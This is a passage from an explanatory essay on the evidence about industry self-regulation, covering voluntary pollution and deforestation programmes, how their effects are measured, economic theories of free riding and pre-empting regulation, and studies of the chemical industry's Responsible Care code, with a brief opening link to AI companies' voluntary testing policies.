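# Does Industry Self-Regulation Work? Evidence from Pollution and Deforestation, and What It Implies for AI

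## What self-regulation means and how its effects are measured

In industry self-regulation, firms, alone or through an association, set and enforce rules for their own conduct that the law does not require. Since the 1980s, chemical makers, paper companies, soy traders and meatpackers have all tried it, mostly by promising to pollute less or to stop buying goods from newly cleared land. Such a promise works if it causes firms to do less harm to others than they would have done without it. People concerned with AI ask whether such promises work because the companies that train the most capable models have written their own policies for testing and withholding those models, and much in those policies goes beyond what the law requires. Older industries have made promises like these for long enough that researchers can study their effects.

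### The range of arrangements

In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) define voluntary programmes broadly, as those that no law requires firms to join, even if customers or campaigners press them to.

Some self-regulation is a policy that a single firm adopts alone. In September 1999, for example, Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management (Nash, *Industry Codes of Practice*). Outsiders discount such pledges partly because the firm can drop them on its own. A trade-association code commits competing firms to shared rules. The best known is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's association made a condition of membership in 1989. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*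 (Lenox 2003) treats joining a code as different in kind from acting alone, because firms that join are investing in a reputation they share with their rivals.

Governments take part in other schemes. Dutch industries signed legally binding covenants to meet environmental targets that the state had already set. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for much less in its 33/50 programme of 1991, which invited companies to cut releases of 17 chemicals by whatever amount they chose to pledge. In private certification, a body outside both the firm and the state sets the rules. One such body, the Forest Stewardship Council, had certified more than 150 million hectares of forest in 80 countries when Potoski and Prakash wrote.

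The last kind is law that relies on firms' own reports. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US public register begun in 1987, requires plants to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Plants work out the figures themselves and decide whether to lower them.

These arrangements also differ in what they require, which affects whether anyone can test them. Some set an emissions target. Others, such as ISO 14001, require a management system with written procedures, named managers and regular reviews. A plant can meet the requirements of such a system without cutting its emissions. Many schemes also produce no figures. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring. She compares sponsors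 who evaluate their own programmes to students who write and mark their own exams.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if figures exist and show members' emissions falling, they are weak evidence that self-regulation worked, because emissions also fall when a new law takes effect, a recession cuts output, a cheaper solvent comes on the market, or an old plant closes. For example, EPA announced in August 2025 that companies had cut their TRI releases by 54% between 1998 and 2023, a period in which the American economy grew by 74%. The 54% figure doesn't show what caused the fall.

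Even the size of a fall depends on the starting year. Borst (2025), in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*, reports that TRI releases in 2023 were 3.35 billion pounds, which was 2% more than in 2022, about 10% more than in 2021 and 21% less than a decade earlier. The same register can therefore be quoted accurately to show a rise or a fall. Firms can take advantage of this when they choose their own starting year. Canada's ARET programme, which challenged companies from 1994 to cut toxic discharges, let each plant pick any base year after 1987. Participants claimed a 67% reduction by the end of 1998, but Harrison found from the programme's own figures that about half of it came before the programme began.

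She distinguishes three standards for judging a voluntary programme. The easiest compares emissions with those of an earlier year. A harder one compares them with the counterfactual, meaning what the same firms would have emitted without the programme. The hardest compares the programme with the policy a government might have adopted instead. She observes that advocates of voluntary programmes tend to use the easiest standard, while critics of regulation judge it against full compliance at the lowest cost. The hardest standard matters most where firms made their promise to head off a law, because a programme might then leave less pollution than no policy at all but more than the law would have.

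The measured effect of a programme depends heavily on the counterfactual, which is what its members would have emitted without it. In an invented example, 100 plants join a programme, each emitting 100 tonnes a year. Five years later each emits 60, and the association accurately announces that its members have cut emissions by 40%, or 4,000 tonnes a year. Over the same period, similar plants that never joined cut their emissions by 45%, from 100 tonnes to 55. If the members had made the same cut, they would have emitted 5,500 tonnes in total instead of 6,000. On this comparison, the programme achieved nothing, and its members emitted about 9% more than they would have without it.

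Joining a voluntary programme may make a firm do worse partly because the programme's target is weak. Darnall, who with Sides pooled nine earlier studies of such programmes, suggested that companies outside a programme may set themselves stronger goals than the programme sets its participants (reported in Environmental Protection, *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, 2008). Membership may also protect a firm from some criticism, so that it feels less need to improve.

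### Selection and leakage

The example assumes that members and non-members are similar, but firms that join a programme are seldom similar to those that stay out. This is the problem of selection, and it means that the same published figures can be consistent with opposite effects. If the members had older equipment and would have cut only 30% without the programme, their actual 40% is a gain of ten points, which the comparison with non-members hides. If they had already planned to close their dirtiest units and would have cut 50% anyway, the programme appears to have made their cut ten points smaller.

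Researchers have found that self-regulation schemes can attract either worse or better performers. Lenox reports that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, some of them perhaps to shield themselves from criticism. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American plants, concludes that ISO 14001 attracted companies that already performed better, and that they improved further after adopting it. Analysts of energy-saving schemes in the 1970s and 1980s disagreed about which bias to expect. Some argued that the firms for which change is cheapest sign up first and would have changed anyway, so evaluations overstate the scheme's effect. Keating replied that a scheme may attract the firms with most to gain from its help, which would have done less than the average non-participant without it. Harrison thinks Keating's argument fits subsidised schemes best.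 A programme that offers only a certificate and good publicity is more likely to attract firms that have already paid for their improvements and want recognition for them.

A separate difficulty is leakage, where the harm moves to a place, supplier or product that the commitment does not cover. A chemical company might outsource its dirtiest process to a contractor outside the programme, or a rancher whose buyer rejects cattle from newly cleared land might sell them to another buyer. Leakage also distorts comparisons between members and non-members. If a member shifts ten tonnes of emissions to a non-member, the member's emissions fall by ten tonnes and the non-member's rise by ten. The difference between them shifts by twenty tonnes in the programme's favour, although total pollution stays the same.

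Something similar to leakage can happen within a single plant when it replaces one chemical with another. Harrison and Antweiler studied Canada's National Pollutant Release Inventory, a register much like the TRI, and found that on-site releases fell by 30% by weight between 1993 and 1998. When they adjusted for the toxicity of each chemical, releases rose by 9%.

### How researchers look for the effect

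A randomised experiment is the cleanest remedy for selection. A lottery decides which plants enter the programme, and with enough plants, those with committed managers or worn-out boilers will be spread about evenly between the two groups. If the groups' emissions later differ, the programme is very probably the cause. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004), a guide to these methods, called true experiments rare, "if not entirely nonexistent", in environmental policy. Randomising one part of a scheme, such as how an audit works, is easier than randomising whether an entire industry makes a promise. Such an experiment can be very convincing about the part it tests, in the place where it ran. But a lottery removes the choice to join, so it cannot settle what happens when firms select themselves.

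When plants are not randomly assigned to a program, researchers can match each member with a non-member of the same size, age and industry. Matching accounts only for differences they can measure. It misses a manager's personal commitment to the environment, for example, which no database records and which may explain both why a plant joined and why its emissions fell.

Difference-in-differences, a comparison of members and non-members over time, partly addresses this problem. Researchers subtract the change among non-members from the change among members over the same years. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, including one in managerial commitment. The result is the programme's effect, provided that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the programme. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before it started, but this does not guarantee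 that they would have stayed parallel afterwards.

Whether the two groups would have moved "in parallel" also depends on whether change is measured in tonnes or percentages. If non-members in the invented example instead started at 80 tonnes and fell to 44, their cut would still be 45%. Members, going from 100 to 60, would then have cut more tonnes (40 against 36) but a smaller percentage. The programme helped a little if the groups would otherwise have cut equal tonnes, but it did harm if they would otherwise have cut equal percentages. The data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

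Instrumental variables can address selection when something close to chance led some firms to join. Bennear and Coglianese imagine an agency that sends invitation letters to a random sample of plants. Suppose 40% of 500 plants that get a letter join, as do 10% of 500 plants that don't get one. The letter has then raised membership by 30 percentage points. If emissions fall by an average of three percentage points more in the first group, joining cut emissions by about ten points (3 divided by 0.30) among the plants that the letter persuaded. The method doesn't measure the effect on firms that would have joined regardless or firms that never would. It also fails if the letter affected emissions in some other way, for instance by alarming managers who read it as a warning of regulation to come. Agencies rarely send invitations at random, so researchers look for a circumstance that worked like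 a random invitation, and readers have to judge whether it did.

Researchers use satellite images to measure deforestation. They compare plots covered by a commitment with plots of similar soil, slope, rainfall and distance from a road, before and after the commitment began. The images don't depend on landowners' reports, and they also cover neighbouring land, where leakage might appear. They don't show who bought the crop or why an owner left the trees standing. Selection also remains a problem, since a trader may make its commitment in regions where little clearing was likely.

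Case histories, which draw on documents and interviews, are the best way to find out why a firm acted. They can change how we interpret a statistic, as the Canadian register shows. Plants that reported every year from 1993 to 1998 cut their on-site releases by 37%, an apparent success for public disclosure. But one Quebec plant, Kronos Canada, accounted for more than half of the reduction, and it had changed its process after federal and provincial enforcement actions. Many of the other large cuts came from pulp and paper mills, which faced new national discharge rules. Without Kronos and the mills, releases rose by 7%. Excluding the plants with the largest cuts would shrink any average reduction, but it is justified here because the legal record shows that these plants were under regulatory pressure. Harrison also grants that releases might have risen further without the register.

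A case history is limited because it covers one course of events and has no control group. Interviews add another problem, because a firm hoping to avoid regulation has a strong incentive to tell a researcher that it would have behaved well anyway. Most statistical studies examine a single programme, so they cannot show which features of a programme matter. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), a pooled analysis of 103 studies, gives this as one reason the research as a whole has been inconclusive.

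### The Toxics Release Inventory

American researchers have often used the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) because it covers individual plants, year by year, since the late 1980s. According to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025), a plant must report if it is in a covered industry, has the equivalent of ten or more full-time employees, and in one year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The thresholds are lower for some substances, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The list includes more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, and EPA counted 21,669 reporting plants for 2023. Plants that meet the criteria must report whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

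The main weakness is that plants report their own releases. Where measurements are not readily available, the law requires only "reasonable estimates", which a plant may base on standard emission factors, the difference between what went into a process and what came out, or engineering judgement. A senior manager certifies the result, and EPA can fine a plant that breaks the rules, but Harrison describes the oversight as minimal and warns that an apparent fall in releases may mean only that a plant has changed how it estimates them or moved waste into a category it doesn't have to report.

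The reporting thresholds and the list of chemicals can also change the reported totals. A plant that processes 25,100 pounds of a chemical one year and 24,900 the next can drop off the register even if its releases barely change. EPA also adds chemicals to the list. *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (Water Online, 2026) describes the rule that made the most recent addition, a compound from the long-lasting PFAS family. Careful studies therefore follow a fixed set of chemicals. The totals are also in pounds and are not adjusted for risk, although a pound of one listed chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

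If every plant reports 80% of its true emissions every year, the percentage changes are still correct. They can be wrong if joining a programme changes how a plant reports. In the earlier example, members' true emissions fell from 100 tonnes to 60. If members reported 80% of their emissions before joining but only 70% afterwards, their reported emissions would fall from 80 tonnes to 42, a cut of 47.5%. Non-members, whose reporting did not change, would still show a cut of 45%. The programme would appear to have worked even though its members did worse than non-members, and no statistical method applied to the register alone would detect the error.

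## Theory of when firms police themselves

Cutting pollution more than the law requires usually costs a firm money, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Lenox doubts that generosity can sustain such efforts for long, because shareholders can replace a manager who gives profits away and cheaper rivals can take the firm's customers. Most theories of self-regulation therefore assume that the firm gains something in return, such as a better reputation or avoiding a boycott, a lawsuit or a new law. But its competitors often gain the same benefit without paying for it.

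### A shared reputation

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who would all benefit from something may still fail to provide it, because each does better by leaving it to others. Suppose an industry has 50 firms of equal size, and each can spend $1 million on cleaner plants. Each firm's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $5 million, which all 50 share equally, so the firm that spent the money gets back only $100,000. If all 50 spent it, each would receive $5 million for its $1 million, but a firm that held back while the other 49 paid would receive $4.9 million and spend nothing. Economists call this free riding, and if every firm reasons this way, none pays.

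Olson thought that small groups, and groups with one dominant member, might escape the problem. In the example, a firm with 30% of the industry's sales might receive 30% of the benefit, or $1.5 million, and would then pay the $1 million even if no other firm did. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) suggests that DuPont was in this position in the American chemical industry, but adds that tests of Olson's theory have given conflicting results.

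Firms share a reputation when outsiders can't tell them apart. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), write that the US government also charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had filled them. They call the shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a fishery that many boats use and any of them can damage. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, add that people remember extreme events best, so one disaster can affect their view of a whole industry.

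Barnett and King measured this effect in the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. They studied 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, not counting the December 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% over five days. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care in 1989, the loss was about 1.1%. After the launch, it was negligible.

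An association can protect its members' shared reputation by reducing their accidents and spills, or by changing what the public concludes from each one. Responsible Care members gave thousands of plant tours and met local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. Someone who has toured a plant and heard about its risks may be less likely to take a later accident as a sign that the company was hiding dangers. Since other research had not found that members cut pollution faster than non-members, Barnett and King suggest that the outreach worked regardless of how well members performed.

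Their evidence for this is indirect. They did not measure how much outreach any firm did, and only about 4% of their observations come from before Bhopal. Other things may also have changed after 1989, although they found no sign that investors were forgetting Bhopal. Their best evidence is that, once Responsible Care existed, accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry than accidents at non-member firms, even after allowing for differences between years. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members', so a firm could free ride on the programme's success.

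### Why weak codes attract poor performers

An association that wants to change its members' conduct has to control who joins and what they do afterwards. If it can't keep bad performers out, they may join to hide their poor performance, which economists call adverse selection. If it can't observe what members do, they may adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts, which economists call moral hazard. Responsible Care's pollution code, for example, required members to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox point out.

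They also describe how a code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and an observer could learn from the differences. Once all the firms adopt the same code, the observer loses that information. Membership then works as a kind of insurance, since a firm that has an accident can point to the code as proof that it was not careless, which is worth most to the firms most likely to have an accident.

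Barnett and King list four demanding conditions that must hold for membership to reveal good performance. Joining must cost poor performers more than they gain from it, and it must cost good performers less than they gain. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Customers, neighbours or others must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Suppose meeting a code costs a clean firm 2 and a dirty firm 8, and the reputation from membership is worth 5. Only the clean firm joins. Without audits, however, the dirty firm can join for the cost of the paperwork, perhaps 1. Once outsiders realise this, membership is no longer worth 5 to anyone, and the clean firm has less reason to stay.

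Trade associations have few ways to punish members. Lenox contrasts them with some New England lobstermen, who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and with the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who ostracised cheats. An association cannot legally destroy a member's property, and antitrust law stops firms from organising a boycott against a competitor. A member that dislikes a penalty can also resign.

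Yue and Ingram think this pessimism is too general. They studied the New York Clearing House Association, a group of commercial banks that clearly shared a reputation, because a panic at one bank could spread to the others. The association could inspect, punish and exclude its members, and Yue and Ingram conclude that it limited the spread of panics. The banks had already worked together, belonged to a close-knit community and could measure what each contributed. An association of scattered manufacturers whose emissions are hard to observe has few of these advantages.

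### Volunteering to head off a law

Fear of a new law can motivate firms to police themselves even when their customers don't care whether they do. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to organise for a law, which involves learning about the issue, raising money and lobbying. If they organise, the political process determines whether a law follows and how strict it is. If they don't, they get only the voluntary cuts. Firms can therefore pre-empt the law by cutting pollution just enough that organising is no longer worth the effort.

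Suppose a law would require 10 units of abatement (pollution reduction), each worth 10 to the public, and would certainly pass if citizens organised. The law would be worth 100 to them, so if organising costs 30, a campaign leaves them with 70. Firms can prevent the campaign by volunteering just 7 units, which are also worth 70. If organising costs 80, a campaign leaves citizens with only 20, so 2 units are enough to prevent it. The pollution is equally harmful in both cases, and firms do less in the second only because citizens find it harder to organise. Organising is often hard because, as Olson argued, each citizen would prefer somebody else to run the campaign.

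The threat is weaker still if the law might not pass. If organising costs 30 and the law has a 50% chance of passing, a campaign is worth 50 on average, or 20 after costs. Firms can then prevent a campaign by volunteering 2 units of cuts, provided they would withdraw those cuts if citizens campaigned. If they have already installed equipment that will keep running regardless, they need to volunteer 4 units. Citizens who campaign would then have a 50% chance of getting 100 and a 50% chance of keeping the 40 they already have. That averages 70, or 40 after costs, so they would gain nothing by campaigning.

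In the model, under certain conditions, pre-emption leaves both citizens and firms at least as well off as they would otherwise be. Citizens could have organised and chose not to, so they are no worse off, and firms would not have volunteered unless it was cheaper than complying with the law. Suppose each unit of abatement costs firms 5 and organising a campaign costs citizens 30. A law requiring ten units would produce benefits of 100, abatement costs of 50 and campaign costs of 30, for a net gain of 20. Seven voluntary units produce benefits of 70 at a cost of 35, for a net gain of 35. Pollution is higher than under the law, but the net gain is larger because there are no campaign costs.

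The result depends on comparing voluntary action with a law that citizens must pay to obtain. If the government would have passed the same law without a campaign, the net gain would have been 50, which is 15 more than pre-emption achieved. With organising costs of 80, the two voluntary units yield a net gain of only 10, which is better than an expensive campaign but much worse than a law passed without one.

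A more serious weakness is that the model assumes citizens know what firms have done. If firms announce 7 units and deliver 3, citizens who believe them do not campaign and end up with 30, although a campaign would have left them with 70. The firms save 20 through this deception, and would save 35 if they delivered nothing. So the model predicts useful voluntary action when citizens are well informed, but empty promises when they rely on what firms tell them. A smoke screen of the kind King and Lenox describe would have this effect.

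Citizens must also be able to rely on firms to keep up their abatement. Suppose firms volunteer 7 units and the campaigners stop campaigning. If the press loses interest and organising again would now cost 80, the firms can let abatement fall to 2 units without provoking a new campaign. This is easier if they cut pollution by changing how they run a plant rather than by replacing its machinery. A promise made under threat is therefore most reliable while the threat lasts, or where breaking it would be expensive.

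### Bargaining, and free riding under a threat

In the pre-emption model, citizens either accept what firms have done or fight it, but regulators can also negotiate. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a firm that bargain over an agreement, knowing that a legislature may impose a law if they fail to reach one. They found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, and a higher probability of a law generally leads to more abatement.

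The earlier example shows why. The law would require 10 units of abatement at a cost of 5 each, but suppose the firm could do the work for 4 per unit by choosing its own methods. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 25 without an agreement, so it will accept up to 6.25 voluntary units. A regulator who cares only about abatement will accept no less than the 5 units expected from the law. They can agree on anything between 5 and 6.25, depending on who bargains better. If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the range becomes 8 to 10. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a strong enough threat could produce the best possible level of abatement, though it might not.

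When several firms face the same threat of regulation, each can try to free ride on the others. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a single firm, which has nobody to free ride on. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) takes up the harder case with two identical firms that each emit 10 units and earn $100. A regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms don't get there voluntarily. Cutting 2 units costs a firm $4 in profit and cutting 4 costs $16, because each further unit costs more to cut than the last.

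| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | Each earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **Firm A does nothing** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | Each earns $64 after tax |

If firm B takes part, firm A earns more by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). If B stays out, A earns more by making the whole cut alone ($84) than by facing the tax ($64). One firm therefore makes the whole cut and the other free rides. They still meet the target, but at a total cost of $16 instead of the $8 they would have spent by sharing the cut equally.

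Dawson and Segerson found a similar result with many firms, where some take part, others free ride, and the industry still reaches its target. This is more hopeful than Olson's argument, but it depends on a modest target and a regulator who can measure total emissions and will certainly impose the tax. In the two-firm example, if the regulator wanted total emissions of 12, a firm acting alone would have to cut 8 units and would earn $36, the same as under the higher tax needed to reach that target, so both firms might do nothing. Segerson and Miceli also concluded that free riding can make an agreement less likely.

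### Norms, know-how and clubs

Some scholars think these models leave out much of what an association does. King and Lenox, who are sceptical themselves, describe three ways in which a code might change members' behaviour without formal penalties. The first is shame. An executive whose company is ranked last at a closed meeting of chief executives may work hard to avoid ranking last again, and an association can also publish the names of laggards. But shame has no effect if members report their own progress and nobody checks it.

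A code may also change what managers think their job includes. Responsible Care's codes made members pay attention to the people living near a plant and to what happened to a chemical after it was sold. If managers come to accept those duties, they may carry them out even when nobody is watching. Finally, an association can spread know-how through workshops and written guidance. A small company may waste solvent only because it doesn't know how a larger one recovers it. Free riding is no obstacle here, because the company that learns the method saves money by using it. But shared know-how gives a firm no reason to cut pollution when doing so costs more than it saves.

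Potoski and Prakash offer a different answer to free riding, based on the economics of clubs. A swimming club can provide a pool because it turns away people who don't pay. A voluntary programme can similarly give its members a reputation that other firms can't use. Members take on costs beyond what the law requires, customers and regulators treat them better in return, and the public gets cleaner air or water as a by-product. Unlike a reputation commons, which benefits every firm in the industry, a club's reputation benefits only its members.

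On this theory, a programme's designers have to decide how much to demand of members and how to make sure that they comply. Strict standards make membership more valuable but put off firms that would find them expensive to meet. If 20 firms join a strict programme and each cuts 10 tonnes, the total is 200 tonnes, while a lenient programme in which 150 firms each cut 2 tonnes achieves 300. The lenient programme is better only if outsiders still reward such small cuts and members actually make them. To prevent shirking, Potoski and Prakash look to outside audits, public disclosure and penalties. Rival programmes can undermine both the standards and their enforcement, because firms can choose the easiest programme. Scholars Strategy Network (2013) argued that competition among ratings systems was diluting their standards and that firms increasingly adopted the looser ones.

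Self-regulation may also be attractive because government regulation is weak or absent. King argues, in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, that firms can regulate where nations cannot, since they operate across borders and often have more money than governments. His argument is a good reason to try self-regulation where no government has authority over the harm, but it does not explain why firms would comply. The threat of a law is likely to be weakest in those places.

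### Cooperation backed by penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that governments combine self-regulation with the threat of punishment. A regulator should begin with persuasion and let firms work out their own solutions. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator warns it, then fines it, then prosecutes it, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. When the firm complies, the regulator returns to gentler treatment. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom, through persuasion.

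The intermediate steps matter because firms often don't believe an extreme threat. Suppose pollution controls would cost a plant $50,000 a year, and the regulator's only penalty is to close the plant, which would cost $5 million and eliminate 200 jobs. The owner may reasonably guess that no regulator would do this over a minor breach. An $80,000 fine is a smaller threat, but the regulator might carry it out. Starting with persuasion also avoids antagonising managers who were willing to comply.

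The approach requires a regulator that can detect breaches. If inspectors catch the plant only one year in ten, the $80,000 fine costs it an average of $8,000 a year, far less than the controls. A friendly relationship may also make officials reluctant to escalate, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the process. Unlike pre-emption, in which a promise replaces the law, responsive regulation relies on a regulator that already has legal powers and holds them in reserve.

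### Predictions that data can test

If fear of legislation drives voluntary action, firms should cut pollution more where a law is likely and citizens can organise easily, and they should do less when the threat recedes. A threat to a whole industry may lead members and non-members of a programme to cut equally, so comparing the two groups could make the programme look useless even though the threat worked. To detect the effect, researchers need to compare places or periods in which the threat differed.

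The argument about weak codes predicts that dirtier firms will join programmes that don't check compliance, and that members will then improve no faster than non-members. King and Lenox found this pattern in Responsible Care. Outside audits and a real risk of expulsion should change who joins and how members behave. Club theory also predicts this, and further predicts that the rewards will go mainly to members. Barnett and King found that non-members gained as much from Responsible Care as members did, which fits the theory of a reputation commons better than club theory.

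If an association mainly changes perceptions, its members' poll ratings and share prices should improve while independently measured pollution does not. If it mainly spreads know-how, members should make the improvements that save them money, and firms that started behind should catch up with the leaders. Responsive regulation theory predicts that the same voluntary programme will achieve more where inspectors can detect a breach and have penalised firms before.

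## Responsible Care and other trade-association codes

Responsible Care is unusually easy to test against these predictions because many American chemical companies never joined it, and members and non-members both report their releases to the TRI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly every firm in other concentrated industries tends to adopt a code at the same time. Researchers then have no comparison group of non-members.

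### From Canada to the United States

Responsible Care began in 1979 as a one-page statement of good intentions from the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, which members were free to ignore. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes how it became compulsory. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed opinion around its plants and found that people living more than six kilometres away judged Dow by the reputation of the whole industry. A dozen companies signed the statement in 1983, as the extent of chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York State became clearer. Others held back because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of care after an accident. In 1984, after the Bhopal gas leak and a poll that showed wide distrust of the industry, the association made signing a condition of membership. Its leaders also hoped to avoid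 the kind of regulation that was spreading in the United States.

The lawyers' fear is the opposite of King and Lenox's idea that membership works as insurance, but both could be right. A firm that followed the code can cite it in its defence, and a plaintiff can cite it against a firm that signed the code and ignored it.

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989. The association's members, about 180 firms, made most of the industry's output. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, although in many of those countries a firm could belong to the national association without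 adopting it.

### What members had to do

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products after sale, and relations with neighbours. They specified which procedures firms should run and which specialists they should employ, but each firm chose its own targets. Each firm also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. In a booklet, the association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them", so long as they reported some progress.

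The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote, a decade after the launch. It had begun to contact slow members and offer them help, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The code required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. To check whether they did, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about the policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group called again in 1998, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

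The Canadian version was stricter. Its association sent each draft code to a panel of unpaid outside experts and environmental and labour advocates, and a typical draft went through six or seven rounds. It made members publish their emissions from 1993 and introduced outside verification in 1994. It also asked one company to leave for not doing the public outreach the code required. The statistical studies below all concern the American programme, so they don't show how well the Canadian one worked.

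### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the smallest accidental spill that the law requires a plant to report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

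Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would typically emit in each year and narrow sector. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, divided by the typical size of that gap across plants. If a plant with 200 employees is predicted to emit 50 units, and the typical gap is 20, then emitting 60 units gives it a score of +0.5. The next year it cuts its emissions by 10%, to 54 units, but its sector improves faster and the prediction drops to 40. The plant is now 14 units over the prediction and scores +0.7, so it has become dirtier relative to similar plants. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

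On this measure, dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990. So were firms in dirtier sectors, large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms whose names or brands business students recognised. This fits the theory that a code without penalties attracts poor performers. The theory also predicts that clean firms will leave as membership loses its value, but King and Lenox found no sign of that by 1996. They also did not find dirty firms rushing to join. They note that members may have scored poorly because they reported their emissions more fully than other firms did.

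After allowing for size, sector and starting performance, King and Lenox found that members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members' between 1990 and 1996. The gap was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. But it was small compared with the typical change in a firm's score from one year to the next, which was about 0.4.

King and Lenox then added firm fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. The estimated gap grew to 0.070, but its margin of error nearly tripled and it was no longer significant. The estimate was less precise because it relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. For individual plants, the gap shrank from 0.021 to 0.009 and also lost significance. King and Lenox concluded that they could not be sure the programme had slowed its members'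 improvement, but could be more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence that members fell behind. It compares the simple annual percentage change in each firm's toxicity-weighted emissions before and after 1990. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The difference remained significant with firm fixed effects.

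It is hard to know what caused this difference between members and non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention to the firms outside it. If that led those firms to improve, the programme did some good, but the comparison makes it look less effective. Members may also have already made their cheapest cuts. The industry reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period, and if the programme helped both groups, comparing them can't show how much of that fall it caused.

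### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's data could not settle the matter. They objected that few firms had changed status and that King and Lenox had estimated plant size in earlier years from an unreliable figure, the ratio of a plant's output to its output the year before. Plants reported this ratio so inconsistently that one whose production had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

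They collected employment data for each plant and looked for instrumental variables, circumstances that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but had no other effect on a plant's pollution. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants. If Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs it less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, all of its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey pressure doesn't otherwise affect. They also used whether a firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of other plants in the same sub-industry that took part.

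A 2013 study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms found that, from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of that decline.

The instruments are only partly convincing. The Dow example works if the company treats its plants separately. If pressure in New Jersey leads head office to issue a company-wide policy, or if engineers take a new process from New Jersey to Louisiana, the Louisiana plant's pollution changes for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. That would make the programme look better than it was, so this flaw can't easily explain a rise in pollution.

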